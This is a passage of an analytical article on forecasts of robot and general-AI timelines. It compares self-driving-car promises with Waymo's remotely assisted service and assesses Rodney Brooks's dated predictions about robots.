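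Some or all of the gap of about four years could come from the harder Turing test in the second question, rather than from the time robots need to catch up with software. Different groups also answered the two questions, so subtracting one group's median from the other's doesn't give anybody's estimate of the time in between.

The gap can also change for reasons unrelated to robots. Forecasters once estimated October 2026 for the weakly general question, which doesn't require a robot, and in the summer of 2025 they estimated July 2032 for the general one. By July 2026 the first estimate had moved 22 months later and the second only three, so the gap had shrunk mainly because forecasters had become less optimistic about the weakly general question.

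The second question does put a limit on the forecasters' views about robots. A system can't meet all four conditions unless it can assemble the car, so

P(all four by a given date) ≤ P(car assembly by that date).

Anyone who gives the general system a 50% chance by October 2032 must give at least the same chance to a robot assembling the model car by then. The 2025 forecast put the chance of a general system by the end of November 2027 at 25%, and so the chance of a robot assembling a model car by that date at 25% or more. That is a bold forecast about robots, given that Rivière and Denain put furniture assembly at the bottom of their scale in February 2026. Forecasters may have been thinking mostly about the software, or expecting whoever judges the question to be lenient about the car.

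### The driverless cars of 2021

Companies have made confident forecasts about autonomous machines before. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project, said his 11-year-old son would be old enough to drive in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure he wouldn't need a licence. In 2016 Ford announced it would mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021, and John Zimmer, Lyft's president, predicted that driverless cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years and that by 2025 owning a car would "go the way of the DVD".

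Understanding AI compares these promises with the situation in 2026. Google's project became Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in 11 cities. Its cars crash less often than human drivers in the areas where they operate. But nobody can buy a fully self-driving car, and people can ride in one only in a few urban areas.

Here too, how wrong the forecasts were depends on the target. Driverless taxis operating in limited areas arrived a few years later than the companies had forecast. Cruise, owned by General Motors, ran a regular service in central San Francisco before it suspended operations in late 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. The companies were much further off about the mass market. Lyft's target was to provide a majority of its rides in autonomous cars by 2021, while the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects such cars to provide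 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030, as reported in AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*.

Waymo also depends on people. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) describes three groups: customer agents who talk to passengers, remote staff who instruct a car when its software can't determine what to do, and gig workers who go out to shut doors that passengers have left open.

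On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco showed how this arrangement can fail. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many sent requests at once that the staff fell behind. Cars waiting for answers blocked junctions, and Waymo paused the service.

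Home robots could have the same problem. One remote operator can look after many robots only if they need help at different times. A power cut or a faulty software update could leave thousands of robots stuck at once.

### How much robots resemble cars

The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins think learning for robot manipulation now feels like self-driving cars did in 2015. Dozens of start-ups had impressive demonstrations then too, and the remaining problem was handling a huge number of rare situations. They also believe the recent breakthrough in robotics is real, as the one in driving turned out to be.

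The history of driverless cars may be too pessimistic a guide to robots in warehouses and factories. A robot's mistakes are less likely to kill anyone. A robot arm that runs into trouble can usually just stop, but a car that stops in a junction blocks the street. Robot companies can also start with one narrow job in a building that the customer controls. A laundry can buy a robot that folds only towels, whereas a taxi must be able to make every turn its route requires.

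The comparison with self-driving cars may be too optimistic for robots in homes. A home robot has to handle objects rather than just avoid them, and it has dozens of joints to coordinate, while a car has only steering, an accelerator and brakes. Homes also lack the lanes, signs and common rules that roads have. Car companies could record people driving with the same controls that the software would later use, but most people do housework with their bare hands, which produces no such recordings.

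Remote help is also harder to give to a household robot than to a driverless taxi. A Waymo employee can look at a picture and tell the car to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. If a robot can't grip a wet fork, a person may have to take control of its arm to pick it up. A driverless taxi also saves a driver's wages, while a household robot mostly replaces unpaid work, so customers may not be willing to pay for much remote help.

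### Brooks's scorecard

Unlike most forecasters, Brooks publishes dated predictions and grades them every year. He made them on 1 January 2018 and plans to keep grading them until 2050. In most of them he said something would not happen before a given year, and in some he said it would happen by a given year. He thinks they have held up pretty well but were a little too optimistic.

His predictions for robots, with the position in mid-2026, include:

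| What Brooks predicted in 2018 | His dates | Position in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| dexterous robot hands generally available | not before 2030, by 2040 ("I hope!") | open |
| robot that can get around almost any US home | laboratory not before 2026, expensive product 2030, affordable product 2035 | no laboratory demonstration, according to Brooks |
| robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | not before 2028 | Brooks already counts it as correct |
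| robot that carries a parcel from a van to inside the front door | laboratory not before 2025, in use not before 2028 | no plausible demonstration, according to Brooks |
| driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | not before 2028 | Brooks already counts it as correct |

Brooks was far closer than the car companies. Waymo operated in five major cities in 2025 and planned to double that in 2026. It would then have to expand about fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong about the 50 cities.

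However, a prediction that something will happen "not before" a certain date is easy to get right. It comes true if progress is slow, if it stops, or if the whole idea fails, so a good score doesn't show that Brooks knows when something will happen. His prediction that robots would not help elderly people in and out of bed before 2028 will prove right unless one does so in the next year or so, but he now thinks it will take much longer. Predictions with a deadline are a better test. He expected some major city to ban human drivers from a large area by 2031, and he now says this forecast is in grave danger of being wrong.

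Brooks also scores his own predictions, and the results depend on how he defines the terms. In 2018 he predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would offer arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. A passenger in San Francisco might reasonably think that Waymo already does. Brooks still lists the prediction as open, arguing that Waymo hasn't delivered what companies promised, because people assist the cars remotely and because one of its taxis left him somewhere other than his house after he spent 20 minutes on the line with customer support. But he counted remotely assisted taxis when scoring the 50-city prediction, which made it harder for him to be right.

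Some of his criticism of humanoids quickly became outdated. In mid-2026 he complained that companies filmed their robots on sets made to look like homes, with wide, clear walkways. That September, Figure tested its robots in 30 real homes. This answers part of his complaint, but the robots made beds, folded towels and tidied toys, which doesn't test how they handle stairs or narrow passages.

Brooks has his own commercial interests. His company Robust AI sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for some jobs. He also has more experience than most of his opponents, since another company he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes.

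### Ten years from the laboratory

Brooks argues that a new technology rarely gets from a laboratory demonstration into a deployed robot in under ten years, because engineers need time to find out how well a method works and how it fails before they can leave a robot to work alone. By that rule, Physical Intelligence's sandwich-making and pan-washing robots would not be in regular use before the end of 2035, which is close to Hurst's estimate for homes.

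The rule is part of a broader argument that Brooks makes in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, which separates research, hype, large-scale deployment and the reshaping of an economy. He thinks new ideas take 10 to 20 years to produce solid laboratory results, after which rapid improvements come every six months or so. Software typically needs another 20 years or more to spread widely, hardware needs longer, and a technology changes the economy only after more than 50 years of large-scale use. In his view, people see the six-monthly improvements and wrongly expect the later stages to happen at the same speed.

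Driverless cars fit this pattern. Brooks saw a talk in 1987 about a car that drove itself on a motorway near Munich, and he first rode in a predecessor of Waymo's cars in 2012. In August 2026 Waymo was licensed to operate about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny fraction of the number of cars in the city.

But the answer depends on which demonstration you count from. Today's service came 39 years after the Munich car and 14 years after Brooks's first ride. Towel folding has the same ambiguity. It reached paying laundries about 15 years after the Berkeley robot of 2010, but just a few years after robot foundation models appeared in the 2020s. Someone who expects fast progress can argue that the count should restart with the new method, which reached customers quickly, and the rule doesn't settle whether that is right.

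One reader asked Brooks whether these periods are getting shorter. He replied that people in every one of his examples had mistakenly thought their own time was different. He admits that he missed one important exception, the rapid growth of Falcon 9 launches. Improved robot software could spread faster than rockets, since a company can send it to all the robots it has sold whose bodies can use it.

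### Sceptics who were too slow

Sceptical forecasts have also been wrong. Holson told Scientific American that his list of challenges for humanoids was partly a prediction of what robots would soon be able to do. Physical Intelligence completed most of the list much sooner than he had expected.

The annual report State of AI wrongly predicted that investment in humanoids would "trail off". Investment roughly doubled in 2025, from $1.4 billion in 2024. The humanoid maker Figure raised more than $1 billion of that in a deal that valued it at $39 billion, 15 times its valuation 19 months earlier. Without that deal, total investment would still have risen by about 40%.

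State of AI had assumed that investors would wait for evidence of paying customers, but they were betting that foundation models would turn robots into a platform for many other businesses. The size of the investment is therefore a measure of investors' hopes and only weak evidence of what robots can do. The money can still affect when robots improve, because a company with a billion dollars can pay for years of data collection and hardware that customers wouldn't yet fund. That gives it longer to find out whether the sceptics were right about the product.

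These errors have something in common with Moravec's. He predicted the timing of computers correctly but expected robots too early. Holson expected a robot to take longer to do a task on camera than it did, and State of AI underestimated how willing investors would be to fund more attempts. Urmson, Ford and Lyft expected the public to be using a product sooner than it was. These cases aren't a random sample, and people remember spectacular failures best, so the errors can't provide a reliable correction factor. But they suggest that an early date for robots in millions of homes deserves more scepticism than an early date for the next impressive demonstration.
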